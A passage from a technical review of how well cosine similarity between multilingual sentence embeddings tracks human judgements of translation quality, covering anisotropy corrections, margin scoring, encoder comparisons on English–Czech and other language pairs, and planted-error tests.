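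Another option is to leave the vectors alone and replace cosine. Rank-based similarity replaces each coordinate by its rank within its own vector, then correlates the two lists of ranks. A rogue coordinate, however large, counts only as the highest rank. L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, so it gives large differences less weight than Euclidean distance, which squares them. Canberra distance reduces their weight further by dividing each absolute difference by the sum of the two coordinates' absolute values.

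The example with the source (10, 3, 0), the good translation (3, 3, 0) and the bad one (10, 0, 3) shows how these measures differ:

| Measure | Good translation | Bad translation | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine (higher is closer) | 0.88 | 0.92 | Bad |
| Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | 7 | 4.2 | Bad |
| L1 distance (lower is closer) | 7 | 6 | Bad |
| Canberra distance (lower is closer) | 0.54 | 2 | Good |
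| Rank correlation (higher is closer) | 0.87 | 0.50 | Good |

L1 narrows the bad translation's lead but doesn't reverse it. Parupudi found a similar pattern in real encoders, using seven datasets that cover sentence similarity, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another. On the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, rank-based similarity beat cosine by 0.053 in Spearman correlation, Canberra by 0.051 and L1 by 0.028. Euclidean distance gave no gain on these nine or the other ten, because it ranks pairs of length-1 vectors exactly as cosine does.

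Whether the alternatives to cosine similarity helped depended more on how the variance of an encoder's embeddings is spread than on how the encoder was trained. They helped E5-Mistral, which keeps much of its variance in a few directions despite contrastive training, but not multilingual BERT, which spreads its variance well without such training.

Parupudi then removed the strongest principal directions and repeated the comparison. On the nine encoders with concentrated variance, removing ten directions raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.417 and reduced the best alternative's lead over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that lead by only about 10%, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. On the ten encoders with well-spread variance, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, which suggests that these directions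 held useful information. Even after the correction, the nine encoders' average correlation was far below the 0.602 that plain cosine reached on the other ten.

### Margin scoring

All of these corrections treat every sentence alike, but some sentences have high cosines with many others. Artetxe and Schwenk (2018), in *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings*, correct for this with the sentences' nearest neighbours. For a source x and translation y, let r(x) be the average cosine between x and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(y) the same for y. The ratio version of their score is

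score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [ (r(x) + r(y)) / 2 ]

The usual value of k is 4. A score near 1 means the two sentences are no closer to each other than to their other neighbours.

Artetxe and Schwenk give two French examples. The four nearest English sentences to the first, which is about farm products, have cosines of 0.818, 0.817, 0.814 and 0.808, but none is a translation. The second has a correct translation at 0.737, and its next neighbours are at 0.499, 0.498 and 0.488. A fixed threshold that keeps the correct translation would also keep the four wrong sentences.

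The table shows the scores, assuming that r(y) equals r(x) in the first two pairs. In the third pair, which is invented, a flawed translation of the second French sentence happens to be close to many other French sentences.

| Pair | Cosine | r(x) | r(y) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products, wrong translation | 0.818 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 1.00 |
| Second sentence, correct translation | 0.737 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 1.33 |
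| Second sentence, flawed translation | 0.750 | 0.556 | 0.700 | 1.19 |

The correct translation ranks last by cosine but first by margin score. Margin scoring can therefore change the order both between different sources and between translations of the same source. For two translations of one source, r(x) is the same, so only a difference in r(y) can reverse the order. If r(y) for the flawed translation were also 0.556, its score would be 1.35 and it would still rank above the correct one. Two translations of one sentence usually resemble each other, so they often have similar neighbours, in which case the margin changes little.

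The neighbours should come from text other than the translations being evaluated. Artetxe and Schwenk note that their method penalises sentences with many paraphrases in the collection. If the collection included ten systems' translations of the same source, these would probably be the source's nearest neighbours, and every score would be close to 1.

Artetxe and Schwenk designed the method to find translations in large collections, and it does this very well. In one test, where only 2% to 3% of the sentences had a translation in the other language, the F1 score for English and German rose from 77.0 with cosine to 94.8 with the ratio score. F1 combines the share of selected pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the method finds. Artetxe and Schwenk also used the method to select 10 million sentence pairs from a large web collection. A translation system trained on those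 pairs reached a BLEU score of 31.2, compared with 30.1 for a system trained on the better of two official selections. These BLEU scores measure how useful the pairs are as training data, not whether the margin score can separate good translations from mediocre ones.

The CSLS score, which Idris and colleagues used for African languages, subtracts the average of r(x) and r(y) from the cosine instead of dividing by it, then doubles the result. Over nine combinations of encoder and task, CSLS had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with how well training in one language carried over to another, compared with 0.34 for the plain cosine. Subtracting a single baseline for each language pair did as well, at 0.41.

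### Whether anisotropy does harm

Despite the gains from these corrections, other results suggest that anisotropy does not always make vectors worse. Tsukagoshi and Sasano cite Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), who found that anisotropy need not harm performance in text clustering. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023), Rudman and Eickhoff found that language models can perform as well or better when training makes their vectors less isotropic. Hämmerl and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Ding and colleagues, in which training several BERT-like models to be more isotropic did not consistently improve their results on language-understanding tasks.

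*Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applied whitening and a normalizing flow to BERT-based document search, and Hämmerl and colleagues report that the search results improved.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each task uses the vectors. A classifier trained on top of an encoder learns its own weight for each coordinate, so it can ignore a common vector or a rogue dimension. Cosine has no such weights, so vectors that work well for a classifier can still give misleading cosines. A common vector doesn't affect straight-line distance, because it cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another, but a rogue dimension can still dominate that distance.

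Anisotropy doesn't always harm cosine either, since Multilingual E5 has a high baseline but rankings that Parupudi's alternative measures barely improved.

Few of these experiments directly concern translation quality. Su and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Gao, Yao and Chen, and Parupudi mostly used ratings or labels for pairs of English sentences, while Hämmerl and colleagues and Artetxe and Schwenk worked across languages but tested similarity or retrieval. Chen, Ding and colleagues came closer in a 2020 paper cited in *Zipfian Whitening* (2024). They applied centring to the evaluation of generated text, but used a distance between word vectors instead of a cosine between sentence vectors.

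Barančíková and Bojar found near-zero correlations with human scores for E5 and LaBSE on Czech. Corrections seem unlikely to fix this, since LaBSE's scores are far less compressed than E5's but agreed with the human scores hardly any better.

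## Cosine scores of good and bad translations

If cosine misjudges translations mainly because the embedding space is crowded, an encoder that keeps unrelated sentences well apart should judge them better than one that doesn't. Barančíková and Bojar's results allow a direct test, because they ran nine encoders with very different geometries on the same English–Czech translations and compared them all with the same human scores.

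### Nine encoders on English–Czech translations

The data come from WMT's 2021 and 2022 campaigns. For each encoder, Barančíková and Bojar averaged the cosine similarity between sources and human references, then shuffled the references 100 times to get a baseline. They also correlated direct assessment scores with each translation's cosine similarity to the source and to the reference.

One of the nine encoders is a control, a BERT network with random weights. It splits sentences into tokens in the usual way but has learned nothing about language, so its vectors reflect little beyond the tokens a sentence contains. Another is SimCSE, a small encoder named after its contrastive training method. The table shows results for five of the encoders on the 2022 data.

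| Encoder | Cosine, true pairs | Cosine, shuffled pairs | Correlation with human scores, using the source | Correlation with human scores, using the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Untrained BERT | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| LaBSE | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| SimCSE | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With XLM-R, a random Czech sentence is almost as close to an English source as the source's own translation. Barančíková and Bojar call this over-smoothing and suggest that it lowers the correlation with human judgement, because bad translations also get high scores. But squeezing the scores linearly into a narrower range doesn't change Pearson's correlation, so the narrower range can't be the whole explanation.

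LaBSE and SimCSE give true pairs much higher cosine scores than shuffled pairs, with gaps of 0.57 and 0.73 compared with 0.01 for XLM-R. But their correlations with human scores are only 0.06 and 0.05. The highest source-based correlation for any of the nine encoders in either year was 0.13, for SimCSE in 2021. An encoder can therefore be very good at distinguishing a translation from an unrelated sentence and still be nearly useless for distinguishing good translations from bad ones.

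Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, design a filter for translated text around this distinction. They use cosine only to check whether two sentences express the same content, and they leave fluency and accuracy to a separate quality scorer. Encoders are good at matching content. For each source sentence, they ranked all the target sentences by cosine and took 1 divided by the rank of the true translation. Over 6,654 translation directions, this measure averaged 0.963 for the best encoder, where 1 would mean that the true translation always came first.

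The negative correlations in the table are harder to explain. The untrained BERT had a correlation of −0.16 in 2021 and −0.20 in 2022, stronger than the positive correlation of any trained encoder. Since this network can detect only surface features, it may give higher scores to translations that copy words from the English source, which people would mark down in a Czech translation. XLM-R's correlations, −0.08 and −0.10, are also negative but weaker.

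Other tests suggest that XLM-R's raw vectors capture the meaning of Czech sentences poorly. On three sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, XLM-R scored 57.9 out of 100, below the untrained network's 60.5. Barančíková and Bojar conclude that this casts doubt on any result based on cosines between raw XLM-R vectors of Czech sentences.

Even the encoders that did well on those ratings did poorly on a harder Czech test, Costra. One part checks whether a paraphrase in different words is closer to the original sentence than a similarly worded sentence with a changed meaning. None of the trained encoders did better than random vectors. Barančíková and Bojar designed these items to be difficult, but a mistranslation can be difficult in the same way, since it may have nearly all the right words and still get the meaning wrong.

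### Comparing with a reference instead

Most encoders did better when they compared the translation with the human reference, which is also in Czech. But in each year, even E5's correlation with the human scores was only 0.05 above that of METEOR-NEXT, the older word-matching metric.

A user without references can have a language model write them. Cui (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Scorers*, tested this with eight language models and eight language pairs, scoring each translation by the similarity between its embedding and that of the generated reference. These scores agreed with human judgements better than numerical scores requested directly from the same models. The comparison shows that generated references are useful, but the baseline is weak, because direct scores from language models tend to correlate poorly with human judgements of single segments.

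### What a trained scorer gets from the same encoders

Barančíková and Bojar also used each encoder as the starting point for trained scorers, in which a small network predicts the human score from the sentence vectors. Each encoder had one scorer that used the reference and one that used only the source and the translation. They trained the scorers on English–Czech data from 2017 to 2019, chose the best version of each on the 2020 data, and tested on 2021 and 2022. The table gives segment-level correlations with human scores for the scorers without a reference.

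| Encoder | Cosine, 2021 | Cosine, 2022 | Trained scorer, 2021 | Trained scorer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| FERNET (Czech only) | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| LaBSE | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| SimCSE | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Untrained BERT | −0.16 | −0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

After training, XLM-R was the best scorer, close to COMETKiwi's 0.67 and 0.49, even though its cosines had been almost the worst. SimCSE became one of the worst scorers, despite having the best similarity ratings and the best cosine correlation in 2021. Barančíková and Bojar suggest that training has more room to reshape XLM-R's vectors, while SimCSE's are already specialised for similarity. They also suggest that size may matter, since the two small encoders, SimCSE and RetroMAE, both did badly.

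A trained scorer can distinguish good and bad translations that have the same cosine similarity to the source. Suppose the source has the vector (10, 0), a good translation (10, 0.1) and a bad one (10, −0.1). Both translations have a cosine of 0.99995 with the source, because cosine measures only the size of the angle between two vectors. Stretching the second coordinate doesn't help, because the two translations remain mirror images of each other. A trained scorer can distinguish them by the sign of that coordinate, which shows the direction in which each differs from the source.

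The experiment does not quite show that XLM-R's vectors already contained the information about quality, because training changed the encoder too. Barančíková and Bojar held the encoder fixed only for the first 0.3 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then updated it with steps up to a fifteenth as large as those for the new network. The scorers also used a learned weighted mix of the encoder's layers rather than a single layer's output.

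The BERT that started untrained reached only 0.26 and 0.20 after the same training, so most of XLM-R's 0.63 must depend on what XLM-R had learned in pretraining. Some of that knowledge may have reached the sentence vector only during the later training.

FERNET, a Czech encoder, barely connects English with Czech. Its cosine is 0.40 for true pairs and 0.35 for shuffled ones. Even so, its source-only scorer had the best correlations with human scores at the system level, 0.98 and 0.96, compared with 0.95 and 0.91 for COMETKiwi. The scorer may rely largely on the Czech sentence itself, for instance on how natural it reads. If so, a measure of closeness to the source would miss much of what separated good translations from bad ones in this data.

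After training, access to the reference made little difference. XLM-R's scorer reached 0.62 and 0.47 with it and 0.63 and 0.49 without it. The reference therefore seems to have helped plain cosine by making two vectors easier to compare, which a trained scorer doesn't need.

### Ten thousand segments from a translation company

The Czech data come from a research competition with continuous scores. In commercial translation, the question is usually whether a person has to check a segment before publication. *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation* (Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that had replaced a dedicated COMET-family scorer with cosines between embeddings from Google's general-purpose Gemini encoder.

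*Why Semantic Similarity Isn’t Enough for Translation Quality Estimation* describes a study by employees of Welocalize, a translation company. It covers 10,000 segments from six business accounts in 38 target languages, each judged by a person as either fit to publish or in need of review. Cosines clustered between 0.94 and 0.99 in both groups, averaging 0.951 for acceptable segments and 0.947 for the rest. The AUC for distinguishing the two groups by cosine was 0.627.

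Zaikis and colleagues first looked for rogue dimensions. Five of the 1,536 coordinates supplied nearly a quarter of the total similarity, compared with the 0.3% they would supply if all coordinates contributed equally. When the researchers removed those five, the r² between the old and new scores was 0.9991. The five coordinates were nearly constant from sentence to sentence, so they raised every score by about the same amount. They were therefore harmless, unlike the rogue dimension that Timkey and van Schijndel found in BERT's eleventh layer.

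They then recalibrated the scores by normalising them and by isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the human labels. Neither changed the AUC much, as expected of rising functions, so the experiment can't show why the scores are in the wrong order.

The third experiment was more successful. Zaikis and colleagues trained LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, on the normalised cosine together with surface features of the text. The AUC was 0.751 on 3,000 segments kept aside for testing. Most of the gain came from the surface features. In the account where the system worked best, the share of words that could skip human review rose from 14.4% to 34.8%. Two of the six accounts met the company's standard for automatic publication, up from one.

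The reported scores may not be true cosines. Zaikis and colleagues describe the embeddings as normalised by design, meaning already scaled to length 1. According to Google's documentation page *Embeddings*, this is true at the default size of 3,072 numbers, but users of the older model, gemini-embedding-001, must rescale shorter versions themselves. If the system multiplied 1,536-number vectors without dividing by their lengths, the scores would partly reflect length. A full cosine calculation would avoid this problem.

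### The argument from semantic overlap

Zaikis and colleagues attribute the low AUC to semantic overlap. A poor translation usually mentions the same products, people and events as its source. It may be unacceptable because of a wrong technical term, a missing negation, a wrong number or a grammatical slip, but these errors change the sentence's embedding only slightly. Acceptable and unacceptable translations therefore both score near the top of the scale.

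*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes an English sentence about someone who wakes up in a cage and enjoys rubbing the rusted bars. The Chinese translation mistranslates "bars" as "pub", so he rubs a rusted pub. People gave the translation 33 points out of 100, even though it keeps the man, the cage, the waking, the rubbing and the rust.

This convincingly explains why the averages are so close. It doesn't explain the AUC by itself, because a small gap can still separate two groups perfectly if the scores within each group vary even less. Explaining the AUC also requires the premise that cosines differ between sentences for reasons unrelated to quality, and by more than the gap.

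This can be made exact. Suppose that a flaw lowers a translation's cosine by δ, and that cosines otherwise vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of σ, following a normal distribution. Then

AUC = Φ( δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Drop caused by the flaw (δ) | Variation between sentences (σ) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
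| 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The first two rows differ only by a tenfold compression, which shrinks the drop and the variation equally and so does not change the AUC. The AUC improves when sentences vary less for irrelevant reasons, as in the third row, or when the flaws are more serious, as in the fourth. Semantic overlap makes δ small. Embedding geometry affects the ranking only if it makes σ large compared with δ, for instance through rogue dimensions that vary between sentences.

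The company's gap of 0.004 and AUC of 0.627 imply a σ of about 0.009. This small variation could have several sources, including differences between languages. LaBSE's average cosine for translations differed by about 0.10 between Arabic and French, 25 times the company's gap. Gemini's cosines may vary less between languages, but with 38 target languages in one pool, even slight differences would matter.

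The formula also helps explain why cosine did so much better on planted errors. Kalogeros and colleagues compared a correct and a flawed translation of the same sentence. Whatever raises or lowers all the cosines for a given source affects both translations alike, so most of σ cancels. A company deciding which segments to publish has to compare translations of different sentences, so σ does not cancel.

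### Doubts about the company's result

The study's own results are the strongest evidence that semantic overlap doesn't fully explain cosine's failure. The dedicated scorer that the cosines had replaced reached an AUC of 0.631 on the same segments. If cosine failed because it measures shared meaning instead of quality, a model trained on human quality ratings should have done clearly better. COMETKiwi did on the Czech data, but on the company's data the two methods performed about equally.

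Welocalize takes the dedicated model's result as a sign that the ceiling was not specific to the embedding scorer. That is fair, but then something other than cosine's insensitivity to small errors may be limiting both scores. The labels may be one cause, because a reviewer may reject an accurate, fluent segment for breaking a client's terminology or style rules, which neither model has access to. The dedicated model may also have been poorly suited to this content.

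The mixture of accounts is another possible explanation. The share of acceptable segments ranges from 27% in one account to 78% in another, and Zaikis and colleagues give no AUC within single accounts. Suppose two accounts with these shares have 100 segments each, and a score gives each segment its account's share. The 105 acceptable and 95 unacceptable segments form 9,975 pairs. The acceptable segment has the higher score in 5,694 pairs, and the two scores are equal in 3,687. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.76, although the score contains no information about any individual translation.

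Ranking segments only by their account would give an AUC of about 0.60 across the six accounts, close to the 0.627 for cosine and the 0.631 for the dedicated model. Either score could therefore come largely from differences between accounts, such as the type of text, with little ability to rank segments within an account. Cosine could also rank segments within each account better than its combined AUC suggests, if its scale differs between accounts.

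The same doubt applies to the 0.751. Surface features such as segment length can reveal what kind of text a segment is, and so which account it probably came from. The higher acceptance rate in the best account suggests that the classifier learned more than this, but only the AUC within each account would show how much more.

The study reports no confidence intervals, but chance is unlikely to be the main problem. If about half of the 3,000 test segments were acceptable, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.01. The difference between 0.627 and 0.631 would then be negligible, and the rise to 0.751 would be far too large to be due to chance. Segments from the same document are not independent, so the actual standard errors would be somewhat larger.

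The study also covers only one encoder and one domain, and its labels are yes-or-no judgements. Welocalize acknowledges these limits and expects the effect to carry over to other encoders, though this has not been tested. The company sells translation services, so it has a commercial reason to argue that a cheap general-purpose score is not enough. However, it had used that score in production itself, and it published the poor result of its dedicated model.

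Removing rogue dimensions rules out a few dominant coordinates as the cause of the wrong order, but a common vector spread over many coordinates would survive that removal, so the geometry needs a further test. Zaikis and colleagues report neither a baseline from shuffled pairs nor the effect of subtracting the mean, which makes a cosine of 0.95 ambiguous. If unrelated sentences score 0.9, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to 0.5 once the common vector is removed. If unrelated sentences score 0.5, it corresponds to 0.9, and only then would the high scores show that the translations share most of their sources' meaning.

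### Six language pairs

If semantic overlap limits cosine, the same encoder should do better where translations are bad enough to lose the source's meaning. To check this, we can use data from *Disentangling Meaning and Language Components in Diverse Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (Nonomura, Fukushima and colleagues, 2026), which correlates human scores with the cosine between source and translation for 1,000 segments in each of six language pairs. The collection, introduced in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), deliberately mixes languages that have a lot of training data for translation systems with languages that have little.

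They also tested learned corrections, which keep the encoder frozen and train a single-layer network to extract the part of each vector that is independent of language. One of these, DREAM, uses pairs of translations x and y and, for the meaning vectors m, minimises

1 − cos(m_x, m_y) + max(0, cos(m_x, m_x′)) + max(0, cos(m_y, m_y′))

where x′ and y′ are other sentences in the same languages. The first term draws translations together, and the others push different sentences apart until they are at least at a right angle. Further terms collect information about the language in a separate vector. MEAT, a variant, also trains the meaning vector so that a classifier can't recognise the language from it. Neither method sees human scores.

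The table's second column gives average human scores out of 100, which Fomicheva and colleagues report for a later test set from the same collection. The other columns give Pearson correlations with human scores for single segments.

| Language pair | Average human score | XLM-R | XLM-R with DREAM | LaBSE | LaBSE with MEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 82.6 | −0.071 | 0.122 | 0.084 | 0.215 |
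| English–Chinese | 62.9 | −0.022 | 0.197 | 0.036 | 0.222 |
| Romanian–English | 69.2 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.717 |
| Estonian–English | 60.1 | 0.032 | 0.421 | 0.550 | 0.587 |
| Nepali–English | 36.5 | 0.059 | 0.463 | 0.547 | 0.634 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.201 | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.571 |
| Average of the six | – | 0.091 | 0.384 | 0.396 | 0.491 |

The gap between XLM-R and LaBSE comes from the encoders, since the translations and human scores are the same. DREAM closes nearly all of it, raising XLM-R's average from 0.091 to 0.384, compared with 0.396 for LaBSE. XLM-R stayed frozen, so its sentence vectors must already have contained the information behind this gain. This is clearer evidence than the Czech scorers provide, because their training also changed the encoders. Correcting the geometry therefore helps a great deal when the encoder has had no training on whole sentences.

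LaBSE's correlation with human scores depends much more on the language pair than on the corrections. Its uncorrected cosines have a correlation of 0.705 with human scores for Romanian–English and 0.084 for English–German. For Romanian, Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala, they are a moderately good measure of translation quality, even without any training on human scores.

Semantic overlap explains the German results well. On the judges' scale, a score from 70 to 90 means that the translation closely preserves the meaning, and Fomicheva and colleagues note that the German scores vary very little, so there are almost no differences in meaning for cosine to detect. A score from 11 to 29 means that only a few keywords are right and the overall meaning is different, and 30 to 50 means major mistakes. The Nepali average of 36.5 is between 30 and 50, so many of the translations will have lost a large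 part of the meaning.

Chinese doesn't fit this pattern, because its average of 62.9 is below Romanian's 69.2, yet cosine works for Romanian and fails for Chinese with both encoders. The human scores may explain this. Fomicheva and colleagues also measured how many words an editor had to change in each translation, and correlated this with the judges' scores. A strong negative correlation means that the two human measures agree, and it was −0.76 for Romanian–English but only −0.21 for English–Chinese.

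LaBSE's correlations rank the six pairs in almost the same order, with only German and Sinhala swapped. So cosine tends to agree more with the judges on the language pairs where the editors also agree more with them. Noisy human scores or translations that differ little in quality would produce this pattern, since both lower every correlation. But six language pairs are very few, and the editors' figures come from the later test set.

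The direction of translation could also matter. Cosine fails on the two pairs that translate out of English and works on the four that translate into it. The Czech translations were also out of English. These data don't separate the effect of direction from that of quality. Testing strong systems that translate into English, or weak ones that translate out of it, would help separate the two.

### Why pooled correlations mislead

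Pooling these language pairs gives a very different impression of cosine. Sun and Wang (2024), in *Textual Similarity as a Key Metric in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, recommend it as a robust measure of quality, based on seven language pairs from Fomicheva and colleagues. Across all the segments, cosine had a correlation of 0.47 with the judges' average scores, but −0.06 with standardised scores, which express each rating relative to the judge's own average.

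If most judges rated only one language pair, standardising their scores removes the difference in average quality between languages. The correlation of 0.47 would then arise largely because languages with worse translations, such as Nepali, had lower cosines than German. The correlation of −0.06 is lower than those Nonomura and colleagues found within most language pairs. Sun and Wang used a different encoder, but differences in the scale of cosines between languages could also hide a good ranking of translations within each language.

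Sun and Wang's regression analysis allows for differences between languages. They removed one predictor at a time and recorded the rise in the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit where lower is better. Removing cosine raised it by 849, and removing the translation model's confidence raised it by 8,786. A larger rise usually means the missing predictor was more valuable, which makes the model's confidence far more informative than cosine. Sun and Wang misread the smaller rise as the greater contribution. On a second dataset, with only English–German and English–Chinese, cosine's correlation with standardised scores was about 0.15, in line with the weak results for those pairs elsewhere.

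### Which cause explains which case

The geometry of XLM-R's embedding space causes a large part of its failure, and the narrow range of its scores, from 0.99 to 1.00, is only part of the problem. Stretching that range would not change the correlations, so DREAM must have changed the order of the scores by removing differences between languages and between sentences that have nothing to do with meaning. Even with this correction, XLM-R reaches only 0.122 for English–German. A better space would probably have improved its Czech scores somewhat without making them good.

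Semantic overlap is a more likely cause of LaBSE's failure on Czech than geometry, because the encoder clearly separates true from shuffled pairs and ranks translations well in four other language pairs. A trained scorer could detect the differences in quality, but the Czech translations apparently stayed close enough in meaning to their sources that other influences on the cosine outweighed those differences. MEAT's gains for German and Chinese suggest that some of these influences are traces of language in the vectors, which a correction can reduce.

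The evidence rules out rogue dimensions as an explanation for the company's segments, but any or all of semantic overlap, the labels and the mixture of accounts may be responsible. Overlap explains the gap of 0.004 better than the other two, but the dedicated scorer's equally low AUC suggests that fixing the overlap problem alone would not have produced a good score.

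## Translation errors that cosine similarity detects and misses

Researchers can test which errors lower the cosine by adding one known error to a copy of a correct translation and checking whether the copy scores lower. Human scores can't isolate the effect of each error because they rate the translation as a whole. Cosine does much better on these tests than one would expect from its near-zero correlations with human scores on Czech.

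### Planted-error tests

*ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) provides 36,476 examples for testing translation metrics, covering 68 types of error and 146 language pairs. Each example contains a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one, and a metric passes if it scores the good translation higher.

In one example, the German source describes a manager firing a female baker ("die Bäckerin"), but the English reference has only "the baker". A metric can reliably score "the female baker" above "the male baker" only by using the source. To create omission errors, Amrhein and colleagues had a system translate both a full sentence and a shortened version of it, then used the translation of the shortened version as the incorrect translation of the full one. In many examples the good translation also has flaws, because real translations rarely differ by exactly one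 error.

*xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) tests sentence encoders with planted errors. In the usual test, an encoder must find each sentence's translation among about 1,000 English sentences, which differ so much that encoders often make no mistakes. *xSIM++* adds about 43 altered copies of each English sentence, with changed names, numbers or negations, or with a phrase replaced by its opposite, such as "in bad shape" for "in good shape".

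They then checked which test better predicts an encoder's usefulness. For each of ten languages, they used eleven encoders to collect translation pairs from large text collections, and trained a translation system on each encoder's pairs. The harder test correctly predicted which of two encoders would lead to the better system in 72.0% of comparisons, and the usual test did so in 35.5%. The usual test's figure is below 50% probably because encoders often tied on it, and a tie counts as a wrong prediction.

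### Five encoders on English–Greek errors

Kalogeros and colleagues applied the method directly to cosine scoring. They took 1,212 English sentences with Greek translations from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated informational texts. Two translation experts wrote 1,850 incorrect versions, each with one intended error, and both approved every item. The errors fall into 15 categories, ten with 150 items each and five with 50 to 75.

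For each item, the researchers computed the margin, which is the cosine between the source and the correct translation minus the cosine between the source and the incorrect one. An encoder ranks the item correctly if the margin is positive. Besides LaBSE and the large version of Multilingual E5, they tested three other encoders: BGE-M3, designed mainly for search; Multilingual MPNet, trained on translations and paraphrases; and Jina Embeddings v3, a general-purpose model. They also ran COMETKiwi, but its margins are not comparable with the others because its scores are on a different scale.

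| Scorer | Items ranked correctly | Mean margin | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 89.30% | 0.0271 | 0.0155 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 88.05% | 0.0387 | 0.0180 |
| LaBSE | 87.73% | 0.0277 | 0.0198 |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 87.73% | 0.0363 | 0.0213 |
| Multilingual E5 | 81.35% | 0.0095 | 0.0053 |
| COMETKiwi | 94.49% | 0.0673 | 0.0441 |

The overall figures don't show the large differences between types of error. The next table gives the percentage of items ranked correctly in each category, where guessing would give 50%.

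| Error | BGE-M3 | E5 | MPNet | LaBSE | Jina | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 85.3 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Named entity | 99.3 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| Number | 96.7 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 89.3 |
| Date and time | 100 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 72.0 |
| Negation | 92.7 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| Unsupported addition | 95.3 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 97.3 | 91.3 | 100 |
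| Terminology | 97.3 | 90.7 | 94.7 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Modality | 93.3 | 79.3 | 87.3 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Omission | 84.0 | 81.3 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 86.0 | 99.3 |
| Antonym | 86.7 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 92.0 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| Unit and currency | 86.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| Semantic role | 88.0 | 70.0 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 87.3 | 99.3 |
| Discourse connective | 88.0 | 48.0 | 78.7 | 98.7 | 81.3 | 93.3 |
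| Tense and aspect | 64.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 82.7 |
| Pronoun and coreference | 61.3 | 41.3 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 89.3 |

In this study, a hallucination is a complete invented statement, while an unsupported addition is a smaller piece of extra information. Modality errors change how certain or obligatory something is, and semantic-role errors swap the participants, as when "the dog bit the man" becomes "the man bit the dog".

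The encoders detected wrong names, numbers and dates, and invented statements, almost every time. They did worst on tense and pronouns. An encoder guessing at random on the 75 pronoun items would usually score between about 38% and 62%, so none of the five did clearly better than chance on them. COMETKiwi ranked 89.3% of these items correctly from the same sentence pairs, so they can be solved.

The margins follow a similar pattern. For BGE-M3, a wrong name lowered the cosine by 0.0696 on average, a wrong tense by 0.0032 and a wrong pronoun by 0.0013. Training rewards the encoders for representing a sentence's subject matter, which a name contributes to but a change from "he" to "she" doesn't affect.

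Training may also explain some of the differences between encoders. LaBSE ranked 98.7% of the discourse-connective items correctly, while E5 did no better than chance. Kalogeros and colleagues suggest that LaBSE's training on translations helps it represent how clauses relate, but they are cautious because the evidence comes from a single category of 75 items. Many of E5's training pairs are texts on the same topic, such as a title and its article, which do little to teach an encoder to distinguish "because" from "although". However, LaBSE was the weakest of the five encoders on hallucinations, so training on translations didn't help with every kind of error.

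Small errors of grammar and tone are common in real translations. Skórski reviewed some of the Polish posts by hand and found errors in case and gender agreement, and slang that changed the tone of the original. He still took LaBSE's high average cosine as evidence of high fidelity. The Greek test has no category for agreement or tone, but LaBSE's results on tense and pronouns suggest that a high cosine is weak evidence that a translation is free of such errors.

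### The narrow range of Multilingual E5

E5 had by far the smallest margins, largely because its scores fall in a narrow range. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a forum thread about the model, the user GiliGold reported a cosine of 0.75 between a sentence about company profits and one about painting a canvas, and 0.82 between the nonsense string "ajkshdk" and the word "here".

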